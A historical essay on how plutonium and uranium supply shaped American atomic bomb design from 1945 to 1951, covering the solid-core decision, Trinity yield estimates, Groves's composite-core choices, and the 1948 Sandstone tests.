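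In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum of April 23, 1945, to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, Groves (1945) reported that scientific difficulties had ended the hope of having an implosion bomb by late spring. Because of these difficulties, he wrote, "the bomb will require more material," and it would also give less explosive effect per pound. A given supply of plutonium would therefore make fewer bombs.

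His forecasts show roughly how far the number had fallen. In August 1944 he had expected 20 to 40 implosion bombs in the second half of 1945, or between three and seven a month. In April 1945 he expected one every ten days from late August, or three a month. Besides the delay of several months, the expected rate had dropped to the bottom of the earlier range or slightly below it. It is unclear how much of this decline came from the design and how much from the expected output of plutonium. The new forecast was accurate, as Hanford's output that October was enough for 3.2 Fat Men a month.

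Groves now considered the gun the more powerful bomb as well as the more certain. He expected it to yield 8 to 20 kt, and an implosion bomb only 4 to 6 kt. But the plants could supply a gun-type bomb only about every sixty days. In the same time they could supply six implosion bombs, which even on these pessimistic figures would together yield 24 to 36 kt, more than the single gun-type bomb.

Implosion was also still expected to release more energy per kilogram of fissile material. Dividing the middle of each yield forecast by the amount of material that the bomb eventually contained gives 0.8 kt per kilogram for implosion and 0.2 for the gun. Groves saw the saving shrink relative to earlier hopes for implosion, but he still thought that implosion would probably be the better method for both materials once the laboratory had perfected it.

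### Choosing the solid core

Until late 1944 Los Alamos planned to use a hollow shell of plutonium. In theory this was very efficient, because a collapsing shell gathers speed and its motion adds to the final compression. But in experiments, shells of other metals collapsed unevenly. The designers feared that a plutonium shell might do the same and fail to form a critical mass reliably.

In September 1944 Robert Christy, a theorist in Peierls's group, considered a core with no hollow. He reasoned that a solid sphere of plutonium would hardly move, because it was already as near the center as it could be, and so would have little chance to become lopsided. It was uncertain whether the shock would compress a solid sphere enough to give a useful yield, but Christy's first calculations indicated that it would. In a 1986 interview he called the design "the worst implosion you could design," but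 one that would convince the doubters.

Bethe introduced the solid core in his division's report for September as a possible further safeguard in case the usual designs failed to collapse evenly. It took several months to become the main plan, partly because calculation was slow. The laboratory had used its IBM punched-card machines on implosion since April 1944, and each problem took almost a month. The first seven problems concerned hollow shells, and the machines began the eighth, on the solid core, around the turn of the year.

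By then experiments had also shown that solid spheres did compress. Peierls, reviewing the division's reports later, placed the decision in January 1945. Jones describes a meeting with Groves at the end of February where the laboratory's leaders agreed to build the implosion model that Oppenheimer favored, and Atomic Archive's *Freezing Weapon Design* dates the formal approval to March. When Conant heard about Christy's proposal, he said this was the first time he had really thought implosion would work.

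The laboratory gave up some compression for reliability. By the density rule, a less compressed core contains fewer critical masses, so it needs more plutonium for the same yield or gives a smaller yield from the same plutonium. The size of the loss is hard to judge because none of the three atomic explosions of 1945 used a hollow core, but everyone involved understood that there was a loss. Chadwick and Chadwick describe the solid sphere as less efficient and more reliable. Later designers returned to ideas that Los Alamos had set aside, including cores with a gap around them.

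A shortage of plutonium did not automatically favor the more efficient design. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hollow core needed a fifth less plutonium than a solid one, so the same supply would provide 25% more bombs. If more than one in five hollow cores failed while the solid cores all worked, the hollow cores would provide fewer working bombs than solid cores would. In early 1945 nobody could have given the real chance of failure with any confidence. A failed test would also have used up a core and left the designers unsure of what to change.

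The plans for the test reflected the same worry about wasting plutonium. In July 1944 the Military Policy Committee approved the purchase of Jumbo, a huge steel vessel in which the first device was to explode. If the chain reaction failed, the vessel would keep the plutonium from scattering so that the laboratory could recover it. Jumbo reached the test site in June 1945, but the scientists had already decided not to use it because it would have interfered with their measurements. They also trusted the design more by then and expected plenty of plutonium from Hanford.

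Peierls thought the laboratory might have managed without Christy's solid core. He said more work on hollow shells would probably have reduced the uncertainties enough for a test, but with less confidence in the result. Teller thought the solid core would have saved a great deal of effort if someone had suggested it sooner. He added that the work on hollow shells was not wasted, because it later helped produce better designs.

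### Who devised it

People at Los Alamos called the design the Christy gadget, but historians have disagreed about whose idea it was. Lorna Arnold, a historian of the British bomb program, attributed it to Peierls in a footnote, and the physicist Frank Close repeated this in a 2019 book. Others have credited von Neumann or Teller.

Chadwick and Chadwick, working in the Los Alamos archives, found little support for these claims. Arnold's only source was a 1949 memorandum by Ralph Carlisle Smith, who had handled the laboratory's patents. Smith called Peierls and Christy joint inventors and did not say which of them had the idea first. Von Neumann's 1943 patent application did include solid spheres, but in more complicated arrangements. Teller himself credited Christy in his memoirs.

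The patent papers also suggest that the solid core was Christy's idea. Christy wrote the first draft in 1945, naming himself as the sole inventor. Peierls reviewed it after the war and added "and Peierls" by hand, and the two men filed the final version together in January 1946. Christy's own draft is not neutral evidence, but Peierls also spoke of "Christy's idea" in 1986 and called it very novel. His interviewer had already credited Christy in her questions, so Peierls's choice of words is stronger evidence than his failure to object. Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also considers Christy the primary architect. Most likely, Christy had the idea and Peierls helped to show it would work, using methods for calculating implosion that he and von Neumann had developed.

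### Trinity against the predictions

The solid core raised the yield that the laboratory expected from the first bomb. In the fall of 1944 it had predicted about 1 kt. By April 1945 Bethe's theorists expected around 5 kt, in the middle of the range that Groves gave Stimson that month.

At the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had built the first reactor, dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated the yield from how far they moved. His estimate of 10 kt showed at once that the bomb had worked, though *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) describes it as a lower bound and about 40% of the modern value. Two days later, Groves reported a yield of 15 to 20 kt or more to Stimson. The Office of the Historian's *The Test* records that he called the test "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone." According to *The Manhattan Project*, nobody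 had predicted a yield that high.

| Date | Yield of the implosion bomb (kt) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 1944 | 1 or more | Parsons's hope for the end of the year |
| Fall 1944 | 1 | Prediction at Los Alamos |
| April 1945 | 4 to 6 | Groves's forecast to Stimson |
| July 16, 1945 | 10 | Fermi's scraps of paper |
| July 18, 1945 | 15 to 20 or more | Groves's report on the test |
| 1945 | about 18 | First chemical analysis of the debris |
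| 1963 | 21 | Reassessment using later tests |
| 2021 | 24.8 ± 2 | New analysis of glass from the test site |

The design, chosen for reliability, was predicted to yield 5 kt, which would have meant an efficiency of about 4%. The actual yield of 21 kt implies an efficiency of roughly 19%. The uranium shell accounts for only part of the difference, because even the 14.5 kt attributed to the plutonium alone was nearly three times the prediction.

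The exact yield remained uncertain for decades. The Los Alamos chemists measured two things in the debris: the plutonium that had not fissioned and the atoms left behind by fission. From these they could calculate the efficiency:

efficiency = fissions ÷ (fissions + remaining plutonium atoms)

The formula gives the right answer only if a sample contains both in the proportions the explosion left. But different elements condensed at different rates as the fireball cooled, so the calculated efficiency varied by about 20% from one sample to the next. The radiation counters of 1945 were also unreliable, and most of the useful fission products decayed within days or months, so nobody could repeat the measurements later. Selby and colleagues traced the official 21 kt to Charles Browne, who led the laboratory's radiochemistry group in 1963. He had supplemented the old data with results from two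 similar bombs exploded at Bikini Atoll in 1946.

Researchers outside Los Alamos tried to avoid the problem by measuring cesium-137, a fission product that is still radioactive. According to Norman and colleagues, one such study in 1995 estimated the yield at 13 kt, and another in 1997 arrived at an average of 40 kt. Cesium is a poor guide because it stays in vapor longer than plutonium does. The Los Alamos team instead measured stable molybdenum left by the decay of radioactive zirconium, which condenses together with plutonium.

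Their figure of 24.8 kt is the best supported, because it comes from a consistent set of samples and avoids the main weakness of the cesium studies. It has not fully replaced the older figure of 21 kt, which Norman and colleagues still treated as the established total in 2026, and the margins of error of the two figures overlap. Both are far above the 5 kt that the laboratory had expected, so using either one makes little difference to the comparison with the predictions.

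Each Fat Man still needed as much plutonium after the test as before, so Hanford could supply no more bombs each month. But the planners had been willing to use a bomb of about 5 kt, and they now had one of 20 kt or more. They could keep the extra yield or look for designs that gave up some of it to use less plutonium per bomb.

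## The proposal to combine both materials, July and August 1945

Trinity also showed that implosion might make much better use of Oak Ridge's uranium than the gun design did. Within days of the test, Oppenheimer suggested using Little Boy's uranium for implosion cores instead. Groves refused. At the end of July he also postponed a plan to combine uranium and plutonium in a single "composite" core, although he had just told the army's chief of staff that the idea was sound.

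### Why uranium was worth moving

A gun-type bomb needs much more uranium than an implosion bomb would, because a gun does not compress the uranium. Even in the fall of 1945, Oak Ridge produced only enough for about one gun-type bomb every two months. In his April memorandum to Stimson, Groves had expected two gun-type bombs in 1945, one around August 1 and another before the end of the year.

The laboratory could use uranium in implosion bombs in two ways. It could make some cores entirely of uranium and others entirely of plutonium, or make composite cores, with uranium replacing some of the plutonium. Either way, both plants would add to the number of implosion bombs.

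Mixing the materials does not necessarily give more bombs than using them separately. As an invented example, suppose the plants supply 12 units of each material a month, and a core takes either 6 units of plutonium or 12 of uranium. Separate cores would give two plutonium bombs and one uranium bomb. A composite core could use 4 units of each, which is two-thirds of the plutonium and one-third of the uranium that a single-material core would need. The month's supply would again make three bombs.

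If the two materials replace each other at a fixed rate, as in this example, the whole gain comes from no longer using the uranium in gun-type bombs. Mixing the materials adds to that gain only if the combination works better than the fixed rate implies, or if it uses material that would otherwise be stored until there was enough for a full core.

### Oppenheimer's suggestion and Groves's refusal

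Wellerstein (2012), in *The Hiroshima Phone Call (1945)*, explains that turning Little Boy's uranium into implosion cores would have given the United States "quite a few more" cores. Groves rejected Oppenheimer's suggestion because he did not want to spend the time. Wellerstein does not say whether Oppenheimer meant pure uranium cores or composite ones.

The Department of Energy lists a message from Groves to Oppenheimer dated July 19, three days after Trinity. According to *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs* (Wellerstein, 2020), Groves told Oppenheimer at that point that the United States would probably have to drop a third bomb after the first two, "in accordance with our original plans," and possibly a fourth.

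Oppenheimer wanted to make more bombs from the uranium, but Groves wanted the first few bombs on time. Parts of Little Boy had left on the day of the Trinity test for Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers would fly. Groves expected three bombs in August: Little Boy in the first ten days, a Fat Man around August 6 and another around August 24. Taking Little Boy apart would have removed one of the three, and the bombs made from its uranium would have come later. The August attacks would also have depended entirely on implosion, which had worked once. Groves had long considered the gun the more certain design.

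American planners did not expect two bombs to end the war. A longer campaign would have made extra bombs in the fall more valuable, so Groves had some reason to favor Oppenheimer's proposal. But he was not willing to give up a bomb that was nearly ready to get them.

### Seven bombs in December

On July 23, officials in Washington cabled a production forecast to Stimson, who was with President Truman at the Potsdam conference. They expected possibly three bombs in September, after those in August, and hoped for seven or more in December. Any rate above three a month would require design changes, which Groves believed were thoroughly sound. He was to meet Oppenheimer in Chicago the next day to discuss them.

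Groves told General Marshall in a memorandum dated July 24, *Plan of Operations* (1945), that the increase to seven bombs in December was "dependent upon" replacing the plutonium core with one that combined plutonium and uranium-235. He thought the new core would cause no difficulty in production, and he expected another sharp increase early in 1946.

This was consistent with his refusal a few days earlier. Little Boy was already on its way to the Pacific, while composite cores would have gone into bombs that nobody had started to build.

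### Groves decides to wait

Six days later Groves sounded more cautious. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, another memorandum to Marshall, he wrote that combining the materials would increase the number of bombs only "slightly" by mid-October. Changing over would first delay production by ten days, which the project would make up in about a month. If he and Marshall decided before August 1, there would probably be no delay.

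That left two days. Groves recommended letting the date pass because new designs could always run into difficulties and because, given the world situation, he thought it wiser to see what the existing bombs did first.

Neither memorandum explains why Groves had become more cautious. Oppenheimer may have told him something discouraging in Chicago, but more likely Groves was answering a different question. On July 24 he was describing what the project could do by December, and on July 30 he was considering whether to change the design immediately. He did not lower his forecast for December, as he probably would have if he had lost confidence in the composite core.

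Waiting would also cause little delay. At three bombs a month, ten days of production yielded one bomb, so changing the design later would hold up about one bomb for about a month. Changing at once might in theory cause no delay, but it would put an untested core into the next bombs when a failure would do the most harm. If the first attacks ended the war, nobody would need the extra bombs in October. Otherwise, Groves could order the change in mid-August and still make up the lost time by late September.

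### Uranium implosion bombs in the meantime

In the same memorandum Groves described another way to use uranium outside the gun-type bomb. One of the three or four bombs he expected in September would be an implosion bomb made with uranium-235 alone. It would have about two-thirds of the effect of the bomb tested at Trinity, but he expected to bring this type up to full power by November. He also expected three or four bombs in October, including one "of the lesser size," presumably of the same kind.

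Groves put the Trinity yield at 21 to 24 kt. If by "effect" he meant yield, two-thirds of that would be 14 to 16 kt, about the same as Little Boy. He now expected one uranium bomb in each of two successive months, whereas the gun design would have provided one every two months. Switching from the gun design would therefore have roughly doubled the number of uranium bombs without reducing the yield of each.

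The plan also carried risk, because nobody had tested an implosion bomb with a uranium core. But if the uranium core performed poorly, Groves would lose only one bomb a month, whereas a fault in a composite core could have affected every bomb. Hanford's plutonium would still go into the design that had worked at Trinity.

### Design or production?

Groves forecast more than twice as many bombs for December as for September. The cable and the memorandum of July 24 suggest that most of the increase would come from better design. The memorandum of July 30 suggests that it would come from the plants instead, because Groves still forecast seven bombs for December even though he postponed the composite core and described its benefit as slight.

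As a rough test, the last column of the table uses Wellerstein's reconstruction of the plants' actual output to show how many bombs each month's supply would have armed if the project had kept building only Fat Men and Little Boys. The estimate assumes that material made in one month goes into the next month's bombs. Fractions represent material carried over.

| Month in 1945 | Forecast of July 23 and 24 | Forecast of July 30 | Same designs, actual output |
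|---|---|---|---|
| September | about 3 | 3 or 4 | 2.4 |
| October | | 3 or 4 | 2.4 |
| November | | at least 5 | 3.8 |
| December | 7 | 7 | 4.0 |

With the designs unchanged, growing production would have raised the number of bombs a month from 2.4 to 4.0, an increase of about two-thirds. Reaching seven would have required better designs to add about another three-quarters. On these figures, production and design would have contributed about equally.

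Without a change in bomb design, the plants could hardly have produced enough material for seven bombs a month. With uranium still going into gun-type bombs, that rate would have required about 40 kg of plutonium a month. Hanford's best month up to the spring of 1947 was November 1945, when it produced about 21.5 kg.

The test is rough because the war ended in August, and the plants might have produced more that fall if it had continued. Groves may also have been counting on more plutonium than Hanford could deliver. In either case, higher production would account for more of the planned increase. But according to the cable, anything above three bombs a month required a change in design, and Wellerstein similarly estimates that the plants could supply a little under three and a half bombs a month that summer with the existing designs.

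Groves warned that as Hanford increased its output, the plutonium would contain more plutonium-240, an isotope that might set off a bomb of the Trinity type too early. The explosion would still be equivalent to thousands of tons of TNT, but smaller than at Trinity. Some of the extra plutonium might therefore have gone into weaker bombs.

It is harder to tell how much of the design gain depended on the composite core. Groves may have believed by July 30 that uranium implosion bombs could supply most of the increase, or he may have still intended to introduce composite cores after the first attacks. His memorandum fits both explanations. The word "slightly" applies only to the period up to mid-October, when a new design would barely have had time to affect the total. The comparison is also with a plan that had already moved uranium into implosion bombs.

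This helps explain why Wellerstein writes that the composite design would have improved the production rate "dramatically." It would have, compared with making plutonium bombs and an occasional Little Boy, but Groves's plan of July 30 already included much of the gain. The planned increase depended heavily on design, mainly on using uranium in implosion bombs of one kind or another.

### After Hiroshima

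Groves telephoned Oppenheimer on August 6, a few hours after hearing that the Hiroshima bomb had worked. He said that all efforts were now going into the next target and would then turn to the one after that. Oppenheimer replied that the laboratory would not be behind schedule.

On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves (1945) informed Marshall that Los Alamos had gained four days in manufacturing the next implosion bomb. He expected it to be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after August 17 or 18, about a week earlier than planned. Changing the design at the start of August could easily have taken more time than the week gained.

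Marshall wrote back that nobody was to drop the bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. The next day Groves told Oppenheimer not to ship the core. In the same conversation, according to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer said he could report on the laboratory's progress with the composite bomb. Evidently Groves's decision had only delayed the new core's use, and Los Alamos had gone on developing it while manufacturing the old one.

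The number of bombs came up again on August 13, when Marshall wanted to know how many he could expect. He was considering whether to drop each one when it was ready or save them for the invasion of Japan, in which case he might have had about a dozen. *The Third Core's Revenge* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that an officer on Groves's staff told Marshall's representative that one bomb was ready to ship and could be dropped on August 19. Japan announced its surrender on August 14.

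Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably have built composite bombs and no more Little Boys if the war had gone on. The surrender removed the reason to hurry. A Los Alamos inventory of August 30, which Wellerstein deciphered, shows that the laboratory was still using the old design. It had made a third plutonium core, cast half of a fourth, and planned to finish the other half by September 5. It was not yet making uranium cores for implosion, although Groves had expected a bomb with one in September. The laboratory did not test a composite core until 1948.

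## Plutonium shortage and the new cores, 1946 to 1948

When the war ended, Los Alamos had a working plutonium bomb, an inefficient uranium bomb and an untested plan to combine both materials in one core. Over the next two years, Oak Ridge produced more and more enriched uranium, while Hanford's plutonium output fell by more than half. The laboratory therefore had a strong reason to use plutonium more efficiently or do without it. In the spring of 1948, it tested three new cores in the Pacific. It stopped making the old cores before the third test.

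### Why plutonium ran short

Each of Hanford's three reactors contained a large block of graphite crossed by aluminum tubes that held the uranium. After months of hard running in 1945, the graphite swelled and bent the tubes. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), an official history based on secret files, reports that all three reactors seemed likely to fail within a few years. Early in 1946 the army shut down the oldest to keep it in reserve and ran the other two at reduced power to make them last. The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, inherited the problem when it took over from the army in January 1947.

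In Wellerstein's reconstruction, Hanford's output fell from about 21.5 kg of plutonium in November 1945 to about 10 kg a month in the fall of 1946, and slightly less the next spring. Oak Ridge roughly doubled its shipments, from 36 kg of HEU a month in the fall of 1945 to about 70 kg by the spring of 1946. In all of 1946 it shipped 839 kg, five times the 167 kg of plutonium that Hanford separated.

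As long as the gun was the only proven way to use uranium, the extra HEU added few bombs. A month's output of 70 kg of HEU was enough for one Little Boy, while 10 kg of plutonium was enough for 1.6 Fat Men, half the rate of October 1945. Plutonium now limited the number of bombs that could be built. Another 64 kg of HEU could have armed another gun-type bomb, but the Commission's advisers considered that an extremely inefficient use of the material. Composite cores would not have removed the limit either. Wellerstein tried several possible mixtures and found that HEU was usually so plentiful that the plutonium supply alone would have determined the number of bombs.

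In early 1947, however, finished bombs were scarce for reasons other than a lack of plutonium. Hanford had separated about 302 kg of plutonium by the end of April. After subtracting the roughly 24 kg exploded in 1945 and 1946, the remainder would have been enough for about 45 Fat Men, but the stockpile contained only 13 bombs at the end of June. Processing and research tied up some of the plutonium, and the Commission was also short of other critical parts and of people trained to assemble bombs. On April 3, the commissioners told President Truman that no bombs were assembled. The plutonium shortage mattered more for the stockpile that the military wanted in later years.

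Uranium ore was scarce too. Nearly all of it came from a single mine in the Belgian Congo, and Hanford's chemical plants recovered only the plutonium from the irradiated uranium and sent the rest to waste tanks. In September 1947 General Groves, who now led the military's special weapons organization, told the Commission that ten times as many weapons would be desirable. But he thought making them with the existing plants would waste too much ore, and he suggested keeping requirements to a minimum until chemists had a better process.

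### The turn to uranium

The Commission took its technical advice from a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer. At the end of March 1947 the committee compared the excellent performance of Oak Ridge with the troubles at Hanford and concluded that finding a use for uranium-235 in implosion bombs was urgent. It also wanted more plutonium, but it put weapon development at Los Alamos first, ahead of the new chemical process and new reactors.

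That summer the Commission's production chief, Walter Williams, estimated that the first replacement reactor would take 18 months to build and the second 24. Reactors at completely new sites would take at least a year longer.

A few days after the committee's meeting, Oppenheimer and several colleagues visited Los Alamos. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, wanted to know how to weigh the efficient use of fissile material against the amount in each bomb, the size of the explosion and the supply of the material. He also asked whether anyone needed bombs more powerful than the wartime models, regardless of how much fissile material they required. He could not choose among new designs without these answers.

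Bradbury's staff had nine new schemes, each of which promised either more efficient implosion or more efficient use of uranium-235. The visitors recommended testing new models of both kinds in the spring of 1948, and Truman approved a preliminary program in June 1947. Bradbury also wanted tests because he worried that the many small differences between the postwar and wartime bombs might together have made the postwar ones less reliable.

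### A stockpile of untested cores

The United States had already exploded two bombs since the war, in Operation Crossroads at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Both had a solid plutonium core like the one used at Trinity. *Operation SANDSTONE*, Los Alamos's own account, says the tests were meant to study the effects of atomic bombs on warships and did not advance bomb design. Hewlett and Duncan add that the instruments at Bikini could not provide reliable data on how well the bombs had worked.

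During the planning for Crossroads, someone proposed using a new type of core, called a levitated core. Published histories explain its advantage by comparing it to a hammer, which drives a nail much better when swung than when rested on the nail and pushed. The planners kept the old core, which was a reasonable choice for a study of damage to ships because damage is easier to interpret when the size of the explosion is known.

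Los Alamos adopted composite cores without waiting for a test. They became available in 1946, and by January 1948 the national stockpile contained 50 cores:

- 36 composite cores of the older solid type
- 9 solid plutonium cores
- 5 composite cores that were also levitated

So 41 of the 50 cores combined plutonium and uranium, although nobody had ever exploded such a core. Groves had been unwilling to take that risk in July 1945. In peacetime the laboratory had a chance to find and correct a fault before anyone needed the bombs, and the growing shortage of plutonium gave it more reason not to wait. Bradbury said of the wartime designs that "we had, to put it bluntly, lousy bombs." Still, the country was relying on calculation for four-fifths of its cores.

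### Operation Sandstone

Operation Sandstone took place in April and May 1948 at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the official report, *Atomic Weapons Tests, Eniwetok Atoll, Operation Sandstone* (Hull, 1948), the Commission wanted to find out whether certain improved designs were worth stockpiling and to collect basic data for designing future weapons. In practice this meant testing levitated and composite cores and finding out which designs used fissile material most economically.

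All three devices had levitated cores inside a modified Fat Man-type bomb and differed mainly in their fissile material. The dates and yields come from the Defense Nuclear Agency.

| Test | Date in 1948 | Core | Yield (kt) | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Ray | April 15 | Plutonium and uranium | 37 | Somewhat more efficient than predicted |
| Yoke | May 1 | Uranium only | 49 | Largest explosion to date, but wasteful |
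| Zebra | May 15 | Uranium only | 18 | Most economical; chosen for production |

To measure efficiency, the scientists needed samples of the debris, as they had at Trinity. Pilotless aircraft carrying filters flew through each cloud, and relays of transport planes took the samples to New Mexico. Those from the first test arrived less than 30 hours after the explosion, so the chemists could measure short-lived fission products.

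X-Ray was the first test of a composite core. Its yield was nearly twice that of the Nagasaki bomb, which had used plutonium alone. Yoke and Zebra were the first implosion bombs with all-uranium cores, the type Groves had hoped to have in September 1945. Comparing the two showed what designers gained by using uranium for a larger or smaller explosion.

All three cores tested at Sandstone were levitated, so nobody could tell from the results how much of the improvement came from levitation rather than other changes. A laboratory with plenty of fissile material could have tested a solid core and a levitated one that were otherwise identical. The series also did not include a solid composite core, the type that made up most of the stockpile. These gaps mattered less for the Commission's main purpose of choosing a design to manufacture.

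### Why the smallest explosion was the most useful

Yoke released 2.7 times as much energy as Zebra, but it would not have destroyed 2.7 times as much. By a common textbook rule, the area that a blast wrecks grows with the two-thirds power of the yield:

(49 ÷ 18)^(2/3) ≈ 1.95

One Yoke would therefore have wrecked about as large an area as two Zebras. With a fixed stock of uranium, the larger bomb is the better choice only if it uses less than twice as much uranium as the smaller one, and even then two smaller bombs have the advantage that they can hit separate targets. The designers considered Yoke an inefficient use of uranium and Zebra a much better one.

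Zebra yielded 18 kt, close to the Nagasaki bomb, without using any plutonium. If the military was satisfied with explosions of that size, Oak Ridge could now supply all the fissile material for an implosion bomb, leaving Hanford's plutonium for others. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, called Zebra the hardest and most important of the three tests.

Before the Zebra test, Bradbury ordered Los Alamos and its engineering branch at Sandia, near Albuquerque, to immediately stop making the standard cores so that all fissile material would go into new models. The Mark 4, the first atomic bomb designed for mass production, had the highest priority, and the laboratory soon put Zebra's type of core into production for it. When the commissioners and senior officers visited Los Alamos at the end of May, Bradbury told them that the tests had made virtually every component of the existing weapons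 obsolete.

Captain James Russell, who directed the tests, reported that they had greatly increased the potential size of the stockpile. The public learned much less. According to Time (1948), the Commission's summer report to Congress said little on the subject beyond mentioning three weapons of "new and improved design" and a substantially better American position.

### Did the shortage steer the research?

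Economists call the idea that shortages direct invention "induced innovation". In 1932 the British economist John Hicks suggested that a rise in an input's relative price encourages people to invent ways of using less of it. High wages, for example, should encourage the invention of labor-saving machines.

The records of 1947 fit this idea unusually well. The government's advisers gave their reasons, whereas economists usually have to infer an inventor's motives from prices and patents. The advisers wanted an implosion bomb that used uranium because Oak Ridge was running well and Hanford was not. In April the commissioners gave Truman a similar account, listing the need for a weapon that made better use of uranium-235 together with the poor state of the reactors.

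The ideas for the new cores predated the postwar shortage. Theorists at Los Alamos had calculated the behavior of a levitated core as early as March 1945, and Groves and Oppenheimer were discussing composite cores that July, when Hanford's output was still rising. Plutonium was even scarcer then in absolute terms, yet the laboratory chose the reliable solid core. After the war, time was less pressing and the imbalance between the two materials was growing, so the shortage helped determine which of these ideas the laboratory developed.

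Hicks's version also fits the Sandstone tests only partly. Composite cores saved scarce plutonium, but the most successful core contained no plutonium and instead made better use of the plentiful uranium.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist who revived the subject around 2000, explains such cases with a theory in which two forces affect what people invent. A scarce input is expensive, so saving it is valuable. But an improvement in the use of an abundant input has a larger market, because it applies to much more material. Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Research goes mainly into getting more from the scarce input if the elasticity is below 1, meaning the inputs are poor substitutes, and from the abundant input if it is above 1.

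Uranium and plutonium could each make a bomb alone, so they were close substitutes for increasing the number of bombs. Acemoglu's theory would then predict more work on uranium, and this happened. After the first composite cores, Los Alamos gave priority to an all-uranium core, and two of the three Sandstone tests used one. The match is suggestive, but it is a single case, and the theory concerns firms that seek profits and respond to market prices. Los Alamos had no profits or market prices to guide it, and learned of the shortage from production reports and its advisers.

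There were other motives too. *Operation SANDSTONE* mentions the decision to base national defense on atomic weapons, which would have justified better bombs even with plenty of plutonium. It also says that the laboratory's survival after the war was uncertain until the tests proved its value. Either motive could explain why Los Alamos wanted to test something new, but the shortage of plutonium is the best explanation for the emphasis on uranium, which neither motive explains.

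In addition to the work on bomb design, the Commission responded to the shortage by starting to build new reactors at Hanford. In April 1948, the month of the first Sandstone test, it also authorized restarting the reactor that the army had shut down.

### What the knowledge cost

Every full test destroyed fissile material that could have armed a bomb. Trinity used the largest share of the available plutonium. Los Alamos had received only about 16 kg from Hanford by mid-July 1945, according to inventory figures that Wellerstein read from a published graph, and the test device contained 6.2 kg, nearly two-fifths of the total. The two Crossroads bombs used about 12 kg. That was only about 6% of all the plutonium Hanford had separated by July 1946, but it was nearly a month's output, and the country learned little about bomb design from the tests.

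Sandstone used up three cores, only one of which contained plutonium. The test ship carried six, but the Commission allowed only three to be used, so the scientists could not repeat a test or add another comparison. They may not have wanted six explosions, since some of the other cores may have been spares.

Three cores were 6% of the 50 in the stockpile that January. Taking them from that stock would have left 47, and a new design could have replaced the three by stretching the remaining material just 6.4%. The Commission hoped for a much larger gain. The risk was that the tests would fail, or that a war would begin before the new bombs were ready.

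The danger of war nearly interrupted the tests. On March 31, 1948, Soviet authorities in Germany ordered inspections of military trains bound for Berlin. Hewlett and Duncan report that the next day the commissioners and their military advisers briefly discussed postponing Sandstone to preserve the small stockpile and bring the bomb assembly teams home. General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, was inclined to go ahead with the first test but thought they might have to cancel the other two, including Zebra, if the crisis grew worse.

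The tests cost about $20 million. Planners had originally expected $27.5 million, according to Joint Task Force Seven (1948), the military organization that ran them, with $20 million for the armed forces' extra expenses and $7.5 million for the Commission's contracts. By June 1948 the military estimate had fallen to $14 million, including $4 million for the following year. If the Commission's contracts cost what it had planned, the total was about $21.5 million. Without adjusting for inflation, that was more than a quarter of what Los Alamos had cost during the war, but little more than 1% of the wartime cost of Oak Ridge and Hanford.

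Most of this money went toward operating at a remote site and preparing quickly. More than 10,000 people took part, nearly all of them from the armed forces. According to an estimate in the commanders' comments in the official report, Sandstone involved about a tenth as much instrumentation as Crossroads but a similar logistic effort, because the site was so remote. Hull, the general in command, wrote that a full year of preparation would have saved people, ships and money.

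The cost of producing a core understated its worth to the Commission. Uranium-235 then cost around $26 a gram to produce. If plutonium cost four to eight times as much, a Fat Man contained between about $0.6 million and $1.3 million worth of it, and three such cores would have cost less than $4 million. The Commission limited the cores to three even while paying for a fleet, because money could hire more ships but could not quickly produce more plutonium.

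It also took three years to get from the first calculations on levitated cores, in March 1945, to the first test of one, in April 1948. Preparations for the tests took only about a third of that time. *Background of Operation Sandstone* dates the advisers' recommendation to April 3, 1947, and the last test came just over 13 months later. Reactors ordered at the time of the recommendation would still have been under construction then.

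Progress was slower in the two years before the recommendation. Many wartime scientists left Los Alamos, and those who stayed in 1946 had little sense of purpose. Even in 1947, the chemists who might have improved the laboratory's processes had to purify metal for the stockpile instead. If one of the two bombs at Crossroads had contained a levitated core, Los Alamos could have proved the design 21 months earlier without using an extra core, though the navy would have found the damage to its ships harder to interpret.

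## How much design added and how much production added, 1945 to 1951

In the year after the Sandstone tests, the American stockpile more than tripled, from 50 weapons to 170. Better cores were one reason, but Hanford and Oak Ridge also kept producing fissile material, and factories began to make bomb casings in quantity.

One way to isolate the effect of design is to compare how many older and newer cores could have been made from the fissile material produced by a given date. By this measure, better design multiplied the number of possible bombs by between 1.4 and 3.5. Records of the real stockpile allow a second estimate, that design accounted for about two-fifths of its growth between mid-1948 and mid-1949.

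### Reconstructing what the plants produced

The secret history of the Manhattan Project that General Groves commissioned had top-secret appendices with graphs of both plants' output. Wellerstein took the uranium graph from a microfilm edition released in 1977. It shows only the cumulative weight of uranium-235 in shipments from Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant to Los Alamos, so he divided by the enrichment recorded for each date to get the total weight of the metal. By the end of 1945, the plant had shipped 231 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment, which makes 257 kg of HEU.

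The recorded percentages may describe either the latest shipment or the average of everything shipped so far. Wellerstein treats them as averages in his calculation. If they describe only the latest shipments, the total rises by about 5% for the end of 1945 and 2% for the end of 1946.

Plutonium production was harder to estimate because the government had deleted the whole graph from the relevant appendix when it released it in 2014. Wellerstein found two copies in a database of Hanford documents, where they had been since 1991, but the scans were so poor that he could read neither the labels nor the scale. He measured the heights of the two curves in pixels and took the scale from similar graphs in the same file. He concluded that one curve probably showed tons of irradiated uranium processed and the other kilograms of plutonium separated. One pixel corresponds to about 1.2 kg of plutonium,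 or a fifth of a Fat Man core. Misidentifying the curve would be a much more serious error than misreading it by a few pixels.

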